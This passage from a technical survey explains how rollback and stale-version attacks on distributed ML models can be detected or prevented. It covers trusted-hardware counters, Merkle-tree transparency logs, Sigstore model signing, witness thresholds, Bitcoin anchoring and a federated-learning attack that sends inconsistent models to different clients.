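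Nimble, which Angel, Basu and colleagues presented in 2023, offers similar protection as a cloud service. It keeps the full records in ordinary replicated storage, while small programs in trusted execution environments hold a digest of the newest record. A majority of these programs must confirm that a record is the newest. The application includes a fresh random number in its request, so an attacker can't answer with an old confirmation. The cloud provider can replace the machines without losing the record, which makes Nimble easier to run for years than a fixed group of machines. Nimble assumes that the hardware protection holds and that a majority of the machines keep working.

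In Lightweight Collective Memory, clients help detect a rollback. Each operation on the server returns a sequence number and a second number that shows the latest point that enough other clients have reached. An operation counts as stable for a client once that client has completed a later one. A publisher that registers version 5 could therefore wait until the registration is stable for more than half the clients. Each client stores only a small, fixed amount of data. In tests with a database, Brandenburger and colleagues measured 72% to 98% of the throughput that the same trusted hardware achieved without rollback detection.

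This protection is limited when the server separates its clients. Suppose client A has seen version 5 registered but client B has not. A malicious server could start a second copy of the service from an older state, in which version 3 is still the newest, and connect B to it. B would notice nothing at first, but the protocol guarantees that at least one client will detect the attack if the server ever brings the two back to a common history. The clients could discover it sooner by using another channel to compare what they have seen. The design assumes that all clients follow the protocol and trust each other, which is reasonable for one company's devices but not for strangers who download models from a public hub.

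A server that recovers a lost record from other machines can restore an old version even when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose three servers, A, B and C, all have 3 as the newest version, and the publisher sends them the number 5. B stores it, confirms, and then crashes and loses its memory. B restarts and queries A and C before the publisher's messages reach them, so both return 3, and B stores that number. A then receives 5 and confirms. The publisher now has confirmations from two of the three servers and considers the update saved, but a device that queries B and C before 5 reaches C will get 3 from both.

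Keshavarzi and colleagues warn that this simple method of recovery is unsafe, and report finding safety bugs in some earlier designs. They prove how many servers a group needs to store one value reliably. If at most k servers fail in any way, at most r of them suffer a rollback, and at most b healthy servers crash but come back for good, the minimum is

n = 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

With one faulty server and no rollbacks, three servers are enough. If that server may roll back and one healthy server may restart, the group needs four. The TEE-REX algorithm does not limit how many servers may roll back over time and needs neither hardware counters nor durable storage. It always gives correct answers under its assumptions, but it may stop responding if servers crash too often. It assumes that the protected programs behave correctly while they run, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has broken the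 hardware.

All these systems can only preserve a version number that someone has given them. If an attacker prevents the whole group from learning about version 5, its members will correctly agree that version 4 is the newest they have seen. A device that uses such a group still needs expiry dates, or some other way to learn what the publisher has released.

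## What an append-only log proves about a model version

A device can refuse an outdated model only if it can find out what the publisher has released since. A public append-only log contains that information, and a device can check one entry without downloading the others. A successful check proves that the publisher released a version, but not that the version is still the newest. Current model-signing tools don't record enough for a device to determine whether a version is the newest.

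### A tree of eight entries

Suppose a log has eight entries, e₀ to e₇. Five are the versions in the running example, and the other three are models from other publishers. The log arranges hashes of the entries in a Merkle tree, or tree of hashes:

```
                      R₈
              /                \
           h₀₃                  h₄₇
         /     \              /     \
      h₀₁       h₂₃        h₄₅       h₆₇
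      /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
    h₀    h₁  h₂    h₃   h₄    h₅  h₆    h₇
    v1    –   v2    v3   –     v4  –     v5
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the rules for building such a tree. The log first hashes each entry separately, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs:

hᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ eᵢ)

h₀₁ = H(0x01 ‖ h₀ ‖ h₁)

The sign ‖ means joining two strings of bytes, and the subscript of a hash such as h₀₃ gives the first and last entries it covers. The log keeps pairing hashes until one is left, the root R₈. The extra byte at the start distinguishes entries from pairs. Without it, someone could present the joined bytes h₀ ‖ h₁ as a log entry, because they would have the same hash as the pair.

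The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is the log head. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that version 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes h₂, h₀₁ and h₄₇. The device starts at the entry and uses these hashes to work up the tree.

1. It hashes e₃ to get h₃.
2. It combines h₂ with h₃ to get h₂₃.
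3. It combines h₀₁ with h₂₃ to get h₀₃.
4. It combines h₀₃ with h₄₇ and compares the result with the root in the log head.

This is an inclusion proof. A match shows that e₃ is in the log, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different entry lead to the same root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, log₂ n is about 19.9, so 20 hashes are enough, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes.

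A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the device stored the log head from day 90, just after the release of version 4, when the log had six entries. The root was then

R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ h₀₃ ‖ h₄₅).

The operator supplies h₄₅, h₆₇ and h₀₃. The device combines h₀₃ with h₄₅ and checks that the result matches the R₆ it stored. It then combines h₄₅ with h₆₇ to get h₄₇, and checks that h₀₃ combined with h₄₇ gives R₈. Both roots depend on the same h₀₃ and h₄₅, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the operator had deleted the entry for version 4, no set of hashes would pass both checks. Laurie and colleagues' upper limit on the size of this proof is 21 hashes for a log of a million entries.

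These proofs require little data. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, built a log for the Linux distribution Debian and replayed two years of its updates, which included 3,010 release files. On average, a client received 2.9 kilobytes for an inclusion proof and 2.6 for a consistency proof, including the data needed to set up an encrypted connection.

### How Sigstore signs and logs a model

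Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduced version 1.0 of a tool that signs models and records the signatures in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The publisher doesn't have to manage a long-lived key.

1. The publisher, or the automated process that trained the model, logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives an identity token.
2. The tool creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a signature that shows it holds the private key.
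3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity. It also records the certificate in a separate log.
4. The tool hashes the model's files, lists their digests in a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
6. It saves the signature, the certificate and the proof in one file, the bundle, which the publisher uploads with the model. Nobody needs the private key again.

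According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version of the Rekor log no longer returns a signed time with its proofs, so signing tools get one from a separate timestamp service.

Once a user has the public keys of Sigstore's services, which Sigstore distributes through TUF, they can verify a bundle offline. The certificate must come from Fulcio and name the identity that the user expects. The signed time must fall within the certificate's short life. The signature must match the manifest, and the inclusion proof must lead to a log head that Rekor signed. Finally, the user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

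*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends repeating this verification just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. The repeated check detects changes made to the files after the download, but not the restoration of an old disk image, because the image contains the old bundle as well as the old model.

### What signing and verification cost

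Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the procedure on nine open models, using the 128-processor server described earlier. They averaged each figure over five runs.

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14.03 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| falcon-7b | 26.89 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.47 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.93 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| gemma-7b | 47.74 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
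| Mixtral-8x22B | 261.93 | 157.26 | 157.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 262.86 | 167.36 | 168.26 |
| falcon-180B | 334.39 | 266.03 | 266.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,275.95 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 |

Meiklejohn and colleagues report that signing adds 478 to 602 milliseconds. The differences between the two columns run from 430 to 900 milliseconds, so their text and results don't quite agree, but signing took less than a second in every case. It made up 35% of the total time for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The tool spent most of the signing time waiting for Rekor. Rekor's second version batches requests and takes a few seconds to reply, so signing probably takes longer now. Verification should still add 6 milliseconds, because it doesn't contact the log.

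The hashing times for the smaller models may be too optimistic for a device that reads its model from disk, because those models were probably already in memory. The server had 240 gigabytes of memory, where Linux can keep recently read files, and hashing slowed sharply once a file no longer fitted. The server hashed gemma-7b at about 28 gigabytes a second but Llama-3.1-405B at only 1.2.

To hash large files faster, the tool can split them into one-gigabyte chunks, hash each chunk separately and then hash the list of results. The server hashed a one-terabyte file this way in 800 seconds, 19% of the 4,151 seconds it took to save the file. An operator who follows CoSAI's advice has to hash the model at every start, which takes about half an hour for the largest models. Some operators will therefore be tempted to verify once and skip the later checks.

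### Whether everyone sees the same version

Meiklejohn and colleagues assure users that they see the same files as everyone else, but only for "a given version" of a model. The running example shows how important this limit is.

On day 130, the attacker offers the device version 3 with its original bundle. The log had four entries when the publisher uploaded version 3, so the proof in the bundle has two hashes, h₂ and h₀₁. The device uses them to compute the root R₄, which the operator signed on day 60, and accepts the proof.

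A stricter device might demand a proof that leads to today's root. This doesn't help, because the log is public and the attacker can get a new proof for version 3 as easily as the publisher can get one for version 5:

- Version 3: h₂, h₀₁, h₄₇ → R₈
- Version 5: h₆, h₄₅, h₀₃ → R₈

Both proofs are valid. Version 3 will have a valid proof for as long as the log exists, because an append-only log can't delete entries. An inclusion proof therefore shows that the publisher released a version, but not that it is the latest one.

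Inclusion in the log doesn't guarantee that everyone has the same version 3. A publisher, or someone using the publisher's identity, could log two different models as version 3 and give one of them to a single victim. Both models would have valid inclusion proofs, so someone has to read the log and notice that two entries use the same version number. The publisher's own monitoring isn't enough, because a dishonest publisher won't report the duplicate.

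Hof and Carle describe a "hidden version attack" that avoids even the duplicate version number. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1, offers it only to the victim, and immediately afterwards releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone else. The log contains both versions and every proof is valid, but hardly anyone sees version 1.2.1. They propose publishing on a fixed schedule or having monitors raise an alert when two releases come unusually close together. Neither measure would expose a rollback, because the attacker uses a version that came out on schedule months ago.

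CoSAI makes a stronger claim than Meiklejohn and colleagues. It says that once producers sign their models, distributors "cannot harm the trust relationship" between producer and consumer. This holds if a distributor alters the model, but a dishonest distributor can still give version 3, correctly signed and logged, to a customer who should have version 5.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with a particular identity at a particular time, but not that the signed software is any good. Sigstore promises freshness only for its own keys, where TUF's checks let users detect an old key served by an attacker. Users have to decide how to handle revocation of signed software, and Sigstore suggests that a small organisation might keep a list of revoked files. The page also mentions a proposal for using Sigstore identities in a TUF repository,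 which would add the missing version checks.

Sigstore's *Security model*, last updated in 2022, describes a log entry as evidence that a piece of data existed before a certain time. Old models also meet that condition, so a proof about a single entry can't show that a device has the newest version. To confirm that, the device needs evidence that no newer version exists.

### Recording the model's name and version

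The log's entries have to identify the model and version before anyone can compare them. The signed statement in the running example contained the words "version 3", but Sigstore's current format has no version field. In *model-signing 1.1.1*, the statement lists file paths and digests. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, wants to add descriptive details, including the model version.

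A device that asks for version 5 and receives version 3 can't detect the swap from the signed statement unless it already knows version 5's digest. A publisher could put the version number in one of the model's files, which the signature would cover. That would help the device but not a monitor, because Rekor v2 doesn't store the signed statements. A monitor can see in the log who signed something, but not which version it was.

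A more useful entry would contain the model's name, its version number, the digest of the manifest and the publisher's identity. The device would check that the name and version match its request, and that this publisher is allowed to sign for that name. Rekor accepts entries from anyone with a valid identity, so the device would need its own rule for which publishers may sign for a name. The publisher would check that it intended every entry under its name.

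Independent monitors could then look for duplicate or falling version numbers. Hof and Carle's monitor already does something similar for Debian, comparing each release with the one before and raising an alert if a package has changed without a higher version number. The public log of modules for the Go programming language is also easier to monitor than Rekor's record of models. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a maintainer can search new entries for a module's name and get an alert when an unexpected version appears.

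### Looking up the newest entry

If the log included names and versions, a device could find the newest release by reading every entry. That is practical for a monitor, but not for a small device looking up one model among a million entries. The first version of Rekor had a search index, but it was a best-effort service, so users couldn't rely on it to return every match. Sigstore removed the index from the second version and plans to replace it with one that users can verify.

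Transparency-dev's *Verifiable Index* describes how a log's index might work, linking a search term to a position in the log as a book's index links a term to a page. The index has its own signed head for each size of the log, so a user can verify every answer. Anyone who has all the entries can also rebuild the index to check that nothing is missing. Transparency-dev (2025) still listed it as a prototype in August 2025.

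In the running example, the index would map the model's name to position 7, the entry for version 5. On day 130, the device would obtain the log head for eight entries, the lookup result from the index with its proof, and an inclusion proof for e₇. If someone then offered the device version 3, it would reject it because e₇ lists a different version. Besides the device verifying the lookup result, monitors have to rebuild the index, because an index that omitted version 5 would give the device a wrong result with a valid proof.

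The attacker can respond by replaying the log itself. He gives the device the log head from day 60, when the log had four entries, and the index from the same day, in which version 3 is the newest. An established device can detect this if it follows Hof and Carle's rule of storing the largest log head it has seen, because a log of eight entries can't shrink to four. A new device has no stored log head to compare, so it must accept only a recently signed one. Checking that requires a correct clock, as TUF's expiry dates do. With a lookup service, the device therefore still needs a freshness check, but on the log head instead of the model.

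Rekor's yearly changeover creates another difficulty. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that Rekor starts a new log each year and freezes the old one. If version 3 came out in one year and version 5 in the next, an index of the first log would correctly list version 3 as the newest. A device would have to search every log that might contain a newer release. Alternatively, publishers could re-enter their current version at the start of each year, so that devices only had to search the latest log.

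The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a different structure for a similar problem. Its *Key Transparency Architecture* (2024) describes a log that works as a database with numbered versions. The log mainly lets people look up the current public key of someone they want to message, but they can also request any earlier version. The IETF's draft protocol links each pair of label and version number to a value and does not restrict what that value is. For models, the label could be the model's name and the value its digest. The publisher would still have to monitor its own label, since only the publisher knows which releases it intended.

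### Withdrawing a version

A publisher that finds a serious flaw in version 3 can add a log entry withdrawing it, but can't delete the original entry. Hof and Carle designed such removal notices for Debian, mainly for packages with licensing problems. The notice gives the package, the time and the reason, and the log returns it to anyone who requests the removed source code.

Suppose the publisher withdraws version 3 in a ninth entry, e₈. By Laurie and colleagues' rules, the new root is

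R₉ = H(0x01 ‖ R₈ ‖ h₈).

The inclusion proof for version 3 now has four hashes, h₂, h₀₁, h₄₇ and h₈, and is still valid. An attacker can present it without mentioning the withdrawal. The last hash, h₈, is the hash of the withdrawal entry, but the device can't recover the entry from it. Withdrawal therefore works only if the device looks up everything the log contains about version 3, or accepts only the newest authorised version.

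The device also has to check who signed the withdrawal. Otherwise anyone with a valid identity could withdraw version 5, and devices might fall back to version 4. An intruder who controls the publisher's identity could do this too, although the publisher's monitor would detect the new entry. Withdrawals would be safer if each named a replacement, so that devices didn't choose an older version themselves. The publisher could authorise a return to version 4 by withdrawing version 5 and logging the files of version 4 again as version 6. Devices would then follow the newest entry, and the log would record who ordered the return.

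### Recording what each device runs

A rollback changes which version a device runs, so even a complete and accurate log of releases contains no trace of it. To expose the attack, each device must also add an entry to the log whenever it loads a model. The entry would record the device's name, the model, the version, the digest, the time and the log head the device used to choose the version.

If the device in the running example loaded version 5 on day 121 and version 3 on day 130, its version number would have fallen without a withdrawal or any other authorisation, and a monitor that reads both logs could raise an alert. A recorded log head with four entries would suggest that someone had given the device an old copy of the log, while a head with eight would suggest that the device had the right information but failed to use it, as a faulty client might.

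The monitor needs different rules for late updates and new devices. A device that still runs version 4 a day after version 5 is released may simply not have updated yet. If it still runs version 4 a month later, it may be the victim of a freeze attack. A new device has no earlier entry, so the monitor has to compare its first model with the newest release.

The main weakness is that devices report on themselves. The car owner who reinstalls version 3 could make the car report version 5 or stop it from reporting at all. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software the machine has loaded, would make a false report harder to produce. To detect a missing report, the monitor needs a record of which devices exist and how often they should report. The operator of a hosted model could likewise log version 5 while serving version 3, and its customers couldn't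 check the entry because they don't have the model files.

Deployment logs would also be much larger than release logs. If a million devices each added one entry a day, the log would have 365 million entries after a year. An inclusion proof would still need only 29 hashes, but a monitor would have to process a million new entries every day. Devices could report only when they change models, but then a monitor couldn't distinguish a device that had kept version 5 from one that had stopped reporting. A public list of devices with outdated models would also help attackers choose targets, so an operator might restrict the log to its own auditors or replace device names with pseudonyms.

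### What a monitor would see during the attack

Sigstore's existing monitor, rekor-monitor, checks that nobody has changed the log's past entries and looks for unexpected uses of a chosen identity, according to Trail of Bits, which has been preparing it for production use. When the attacker gives version 3 to the device on day 130, both checks pass because the log is intact and nobody has used the publisher's identity since day 120. The monitor reported version 3 when it came out on day 60, but the publisher recognised it as its own release.

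The result depends on whether the attacker has to sign anything. The table shows what each log would contain, assuming that entries include version numbers and devices report truthfully.

| Event | Release log | Deployment log |
|---|---|---|
| A network attacker gives one device version 3 | Nothing new | One device falls from version 5 to version 3 |
| An intruder points "main" at version 3 | Nothing new | Many devices fall to version 3 |
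| An intruder signs the files of version 3 again as version 6 | An unexpected version 6 under the publisher's identity | Devices move to version 6 |
| An attacker hides version 5 from a device on version 4 | Nothing new | The device stays on version 4 |
| The publisher returns everyone to version 4 | Withdrawal of version 5, then version 6 with the files of version 4 | Devices move to version 6 |

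The release log exposes only the attack in which the intruder re-signs the old files. The publisher would see an entry it hadn't made, even if the intruder had changed a byte to give the files a new digest. That attack would look like an ordinary update in the deployment log, so a monitor has to read both logs.

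## Why several parties must watch the log

So far we have assumed that the log's operator gives everyone the same log. An operator who helps the attacker can give a device a different log from the one the publisher and monitors read, or an old copy of the real log. The device can't detect either trick from the operator's answers alone, so it needs evidence from someone else.

### Split views and stale views

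Suppose a device last contacted the log on day 60, when the log had four entries and version 3 was the newest model. It stored the log head with root R₄. On day 130, the true log has eight entries and root R₈.

In a split view, the operator gives the device an incompatible history. The operator copies the first four entries into a second log, then continues it with other publishers' models in place of versions 4 and 5. This log also has eight entries, but its root is R₈′, which the operator signs with today's date. The consistency proof from R₄ to R₈′ is valid because the second log extends the first four entries. A correct search of the second log finds that version 3 is the newest.

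Comparing log heads exposes this attack. R₈ and R₈′ cover the same number of entries but have different roots, so anyone who holds both signed heads can prove that the operator cheated. If the two logs had different lengths, the operator could not supply a consistency proof between them. The operator also has to keep the device on the second log permanently, because no later head of the true log will extend R₈′. A device that had already stored R₈ would be safe from this version of the attack, since every log that extends R₈ contains version 5.

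In a stale view, the device gets the true head from day 60, R₄, and nothing newer. Every consistency proof still passes, because R₈ extends R₄. The attacker can let the device catch up later without leaving a contradiction. Comparing R₄ with R₈ would show that the device is behind, but wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, because the operator did sign R₄ on day 60.

Requiring a recent timestamp stops an outsider who replays the old head, but not a dishonest operator, who can sign R₄ again and date it day 130. Comparing the new head with one from day 120 that has eight entries would expose the operator, since the log can't have shrunk. But the device has only the new head, so it still has to hear from someone who holds one with more entries.

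### Gossip between devices

Devices can exchange the heads they have seen, which is called gossip. If a device with R₈′ exchanges heads with one that has R₈, it has proof of a split view, and a device with R₄ can detect that a later head exists. Gossip helps against both attacks, provided the victim can reach a party that the attacker isn't also deceiving.

Gossip protocols have been hard to put into practice. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reported that almost nobody had deployed one, and attributed this to designs that required changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication between many participants, or a blockchain.

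*Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017) objects that gossip detects an attack only after the victim has accepted the bad file. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can also block the messages. One proposed protocol for website certificates keeps recent items in a fixed-size pool and eventually drops them, so the attacker only has to block gossip until the head that proves the attack has been dropped. Malicious software could also turn gossip off. This danger is smaller in a rollback, because version 3 is the publisher's own model and ordinary weights contain no program that could interfere. But a car owner who wants version 3 back could turn gossip off himself.

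### Witnesses and the threshold

Witnesses make the comparison before a device accepts a head. The protocol that Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues propose works like this:

1. The operator sends its new log head to every witness.
2. Each witness checks the operator's signature and replies with the largest head it has stored.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof from that head to the new one.
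4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new head. If not, it can send both heads to an auditor.
5. A device asks the witnesses for their recent heads, which they sign on request. It accepts the largest head that enough of them have signed.

Witnesses don't need to contact each other or store the log's entries. Each head is 112 bytes. In a test with a log of about 67 million entries, checking a consistency proof for 30 new entries took about 6 microseconds. Collecting the signatures took about a fifth of a second, nearly all of it network delay, but Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the network on one workstation.

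How many signatures are enough? Let n be the number of witnesses and k the number of signatures that a device requires. Suppose that R₈ and R₈′ both have k signatures, which makes 2k in total. If every witness had signed only one of the two, there could be at most n signatures. Each signature beyond n must come from a witness that signed both heads, so the number of such witnesses is at least

2k − n.

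An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads. If at most f witnesses are dishonest, the attack is impossible as long as 2k − n is greater than f, or

k ≥ (n + f + 1) / 2.

If up to three of ten witnesses may be dishonest, k must be at least 7. For two conflicting heads to be accepted, at least four witnesses would then have to sign both. At least one of those four would be honest and refuse, so the operator can't get both accepted. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same threshold in different notation.

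A device can choose a different k, as these results for ten witnesses show:

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must sign both heads | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Missing answers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. Suppose the publisher's list and the device's list share only nine of their ten names. Each required set of seven can then include the one unshared witness and six of the nine shared ones, so as few as three witnesses may have signed both heads, and all three may be dishonest. Replacing one witness without updating every device is therefore enough to lose the guarantee. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave changes to the list for future research.

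The witnesses must also be independent. Ten witnesses on one company's servers offer little more protection than one, because whoever takes over that company controls them all. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the operators of other logs could act as witnesses, and that a device could require the signature of a specially trusted witness. For models, the witnesses might be competing hubs and large publishers.

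Witnesses only establish that everyone has the same log. If an intruder signs the old files again as version 6, honest witnesses will sign the head that contains this entry, because the log has grown correctly. The publisher's monitor still has to find the entry.

### What the threshold costs in availability

Raising k protects against more dishonest witnesses but allows fewer missing answers. Dishonest witnesses can exploit this by staying silent. With ten witnesses and k = 7, if three stay silent, all the other seven have to answer.

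Let U be the share of witnesses online when the device asks. In the worst case, all f dishonest witnesses are among them and refuse to help, so the device needs Un − f ≥ k, or

U ≥ (k + f) / n.

For the ten witnesses, this gives U = 1, so no honest witness may ever be offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider perfect availability unrealistic. If each of the seven honest witnesses is independently online 90% of the time, all seven will be online at once only about 48% of the time. If each is online 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 93%. If all ten witnesses are honest and each is online 90% of the time, at least seven will be online about 99% of the time.

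Adding honest witnesses would lower the required availability. With twenty witnesses, still at most three of them dishonest, k is 12 and the requirement falls from 100% to 75%.

A device can also ask each witness for several recent heads, not just the latest, which makes it more likely to find one that k witnesses share. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' simulation of a certificate system with witnesses that were online 99% of the time, devices had to request four heads per log to find a new shared head for half the logs, and ten to find one for 90% of them. With fewer honest witnesses that were online 90% of the time, devices had to request 16 heads per log to find one for half the logs. An older shared head may not cover the newest log entries, so a device should limit how old a head it accepts.

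### Why witness signatures need dates

A witness signature from day 60 is still valid on day 130. An attacker who kept the four-entry head and its seven signatures can give them to a new device, which will accept them. The threshold rules out two conflicting histories, but the old head doesn't conflict with later ones.

In the 2020 protocol, the witnesses sign the operator's timestamp along with the head, but they don't add their own date. Their signatures stop an outsider from changing the timestamp, but a dishonest operator can still prepare an attack in advance. On day 60, the operator could sign the four-entry head, date it day 130 and send it to the witnesses. The published steps require a witness to check the signature and the consistency proof, but not to compare the timestamp with its own clock. The operator could therefore collect seven signatures and keep the signed head for later.

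The witnesses can prevent this by adding the date on which they sign, but the date must mean "this was the largest head I had seen on this day". Witnesses in the 2020 protocol sign a whole list of recent heads on request, so if they simply dated every signature, an honest witness might put today's date on R₄ just because R₄ was still in its list.

With such dates, the threshold also counters stale views. Suppose the publisher treats version 5 as released only after seven witnesses have signed the head with eight entries, which happens on day 120. The device requires seven signatures from the past seven days. Any seven witnesses include at least four of those that signed on day 120, and at least one of the four is honest. That witness will no longer sign an older head as its newest. Its last signature on an older head dates from day 120 at the latest, so the device will reject any older head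 after day 127.

Witnesses now have to sign regularly even when the log hasn't changed, and the device needs a correct clock. A device that can reach the witnesses directly can avoid relying on its clock by sending them a fresh random number to include in their signatures, as applications do with Nimble.

### Several independent logs

A publisher can also enter each release in several logs run by different operators. Hof and Carle suggest this mainly so that updates continue when one log is unavailable. In their proposal, devices would contact all the logs and require a certain number to confirm a release.

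The device has to query each log for the newest version and accept the highest one that the publisher has signed and not withdrawn. Counting confirmations doesn't stop a rollback, because every log contains version 3 and will confirm it. The same overlap calculation applies to these queries: if the publisher enters version 5 in three of four logs and the device gets responses from three, at least two of those three contain version 5, so one dishonest operator can't hide it. However, each log has to store all the entries and needs its own monitors, whereas a witness stores only heads.

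Hof and Carle also propose cross-logging, in which one log's root becomes an entry in another operator's log. A device can then require proof that the second log contains the head it has received. If the first operator submits both R₈ and R₈′, a monitor of the second log will find two different roots for the same number of entries. If the operator submits only R₈, the device will reject R₈′. Cross-logging needs less cooperation than a group of witnesses, but R₄ also stays in the second log permanently, so the device must still check that the log contains no later root than the one it received.

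Expiry dates can limit the damage when nobody makes that check. Debian's signed release files are valid for two weeks, which limits how long a stale log could keep a device on an old release, provided the device's clock is right.

### Anchoring a log in a blockchain

Contour uses Bitcoin to prevent split views, so it doesn't need a chosen group of witnesses. Bitcoin's participants add a block of transactions to a shared ledger about every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the previous block. Making a valid block takes so much computation that replacing past blocks is extremely expensive.

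The publisher puts the digests of many files in a hash tree and includes the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The device receives two inclusion proofs, one linking its file to that root and the other linking the transaction to a block. It also checks that the transaction came from the publisher's Bitcoin address. To verify the proofs, the device keeps a short header for every block, which required downloading about 40 megabytes in December 2017. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn tested the design on Debian's software packages, where four transactions a day would have cost about $17.

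By one estimate, an attacker would need over $2 billion of equipment to replace blocks for everyone. An attacker who controls one device's connection has an easier task, because he can cut the device off from the real network and make new blocks only for it. If the device waits for six blocks before trusting a transaction, the attack would cost about $8.3 million over a week, but the blocks would arrive more than a day apart. If the device treated three hours without a block as a sign of attack, the cost would rise to about $92 million.

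Almost all of this money would go toward mining machines. Someone who already owned enough machines would mainly lose the rewards for mining six real blocks, which Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimate at $871,500. All these figures are based on prices and equipment in December 2017.

An attacker who only wants a rollback doesn't have to pay any of this. Version 3 has a genuine transaction in a genuine block, so it passes Contour's check, which tests only whether the file is in the ledger. The device won't detect the later transaction for version 5, because block headers don't list transactions. Monitors can find it, but they need the full ledger, which took up 145 gigabytes at the time.

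The publisher could reduce this problem by recording its current version in Bitcoin every day, and devices could require a record from one of the latest blocks. The attacker would then have to keep the device's copy of the ledger out of date. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn recognise that the attacker could pause a device at an old block, though the three-hour rule would catch a simple pause.

It wouldn't catch an attacker who passes on old blocks slowly. Suppose a new device joins on day 130 and the attacker gives it only the blocks up to day 85, when version 3 was the newest. About 720 real blocks were made between day 85 and the release of version 4 on day 90. By passing on one of these at intervals of just under three hours, the attacker can keep the device on version 3 for about 90 days without making a single block. So although Bitcoin makes a split view expensive, an attacker can still show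 a stale view at very little expense to a device that doesn't know the date. To detect this, the device has to compare the dates in the blocks with a correct clock.

### Fortress and the users' own contacts

Witnesses, outside logs and blockchains all depend on somebody other than the operator and its users. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) tries to avoid this dependence by using the contacts users already have, such as those in a messaging service.

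The users' messages pass through the server they are trying to check. If the server gives Alice and Bob different log heads, it can alter their messages so that neither finds out. Signatures would prevent this if Alice and Bob knew each other's public keys. But people replace their phones and create new keys, and the server that distributes those keys could send false ones.

Fortress divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the server sends every user a "post", which could be a log head, and a digest of everyone's current public keys. Each user signs what they received, and the server forwards the signed message, which it can't forge, to that user's contacts and their contacts' contacts. If two users hold different digests that the server signed for the same epoch, together they can publicly prove that the server misbehaved.

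A user who gets a new phone reaches one person through a channel outside the system, for instance by scanning a code on a friend's screen. The user's other contacts accept the new key only after more than half of the user's contacts have confirmed it, so one stolen key isn't enough to introduce a false key. If the server is honest, the system needs no other communication outside it.

Kucherenko and colleagues prove that within four epochs, either any two users hold the same post or someone has a proof that the server cheated. Users wait before relying on a post, so a new release would reach them about three epochs late. The proof assumes that everybody is always online, that contacts never change and that users start with the right keys. It also assumes that each neighbourhood of contacts and their contacts has at most one user whose keys have been stolen. The researchers say that Fortress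 isn't ready to deploy and present it as a first demonstration that such a system is possible.

The published specification also seems to have a gap. It lists three kinds of proof that the public should accept, which cover conflicting key digests, false proofs about keys, and key changes that come too close together. It doesn't list two different posts with the same key digest. If the posts are log heads, two such posts are the evidence of a split view, so an implementation would have to add this case or include the post in the digest.

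Fortress could expose a stale view that affects only some users. Because each post belongs to a numbered epoch, the protocol would detect a disagreement if the server sent the day-60 head to one device and the day-130 head to others. If the server sent the day-60 head to everyone, the protocol would detect no disagreement, though a publisher among the users would probably notice that version 5 was missing. It is less clear who the contacts would be when the users are servers that download models. One company's machines could check each other, but unrelated customers of a hub usually have no reason to know each other.

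### Federated learning

Federated learning depends on many clients receiving the same model. A server sends the current model to clients, such as phones, which each train it on private data and return an update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, is supposed to hide each client's contribution by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

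Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a dishonest server can get around this by sending different models to different clients. It sends the normal model to its target and a crippled one to everybody else. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. By setting the weights before this function to zero and the added constants to zero or less, the server makes a layer that always outputs zero and can't learn. Clients with the crippled model return updates of zero, so the sum is

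0 + 0 + … + g = g,

where g is the target's update. The server can then use g to reconstruct some of the target's training images. The attack works with any number of clients and doesn't break the cryptography.

The other clients can easily notice that their updates are zero, but the target can't see this. A less noticeable version of the attack disables only two of the network's parameters and detects whether the target trained on a particular image. It was about 99% accurate when clients trained on up to 128 images at a time.

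Another variant comes close to a targeted rollback. The server sends the other clients a well-trained model and the target a less-trained one, which could come from an earlier round. Training changes the well-trained model only slightly, so the target's large update dominates the sum. The server gets a noisier copy of the target's update, but no client receives an obviously broken model.

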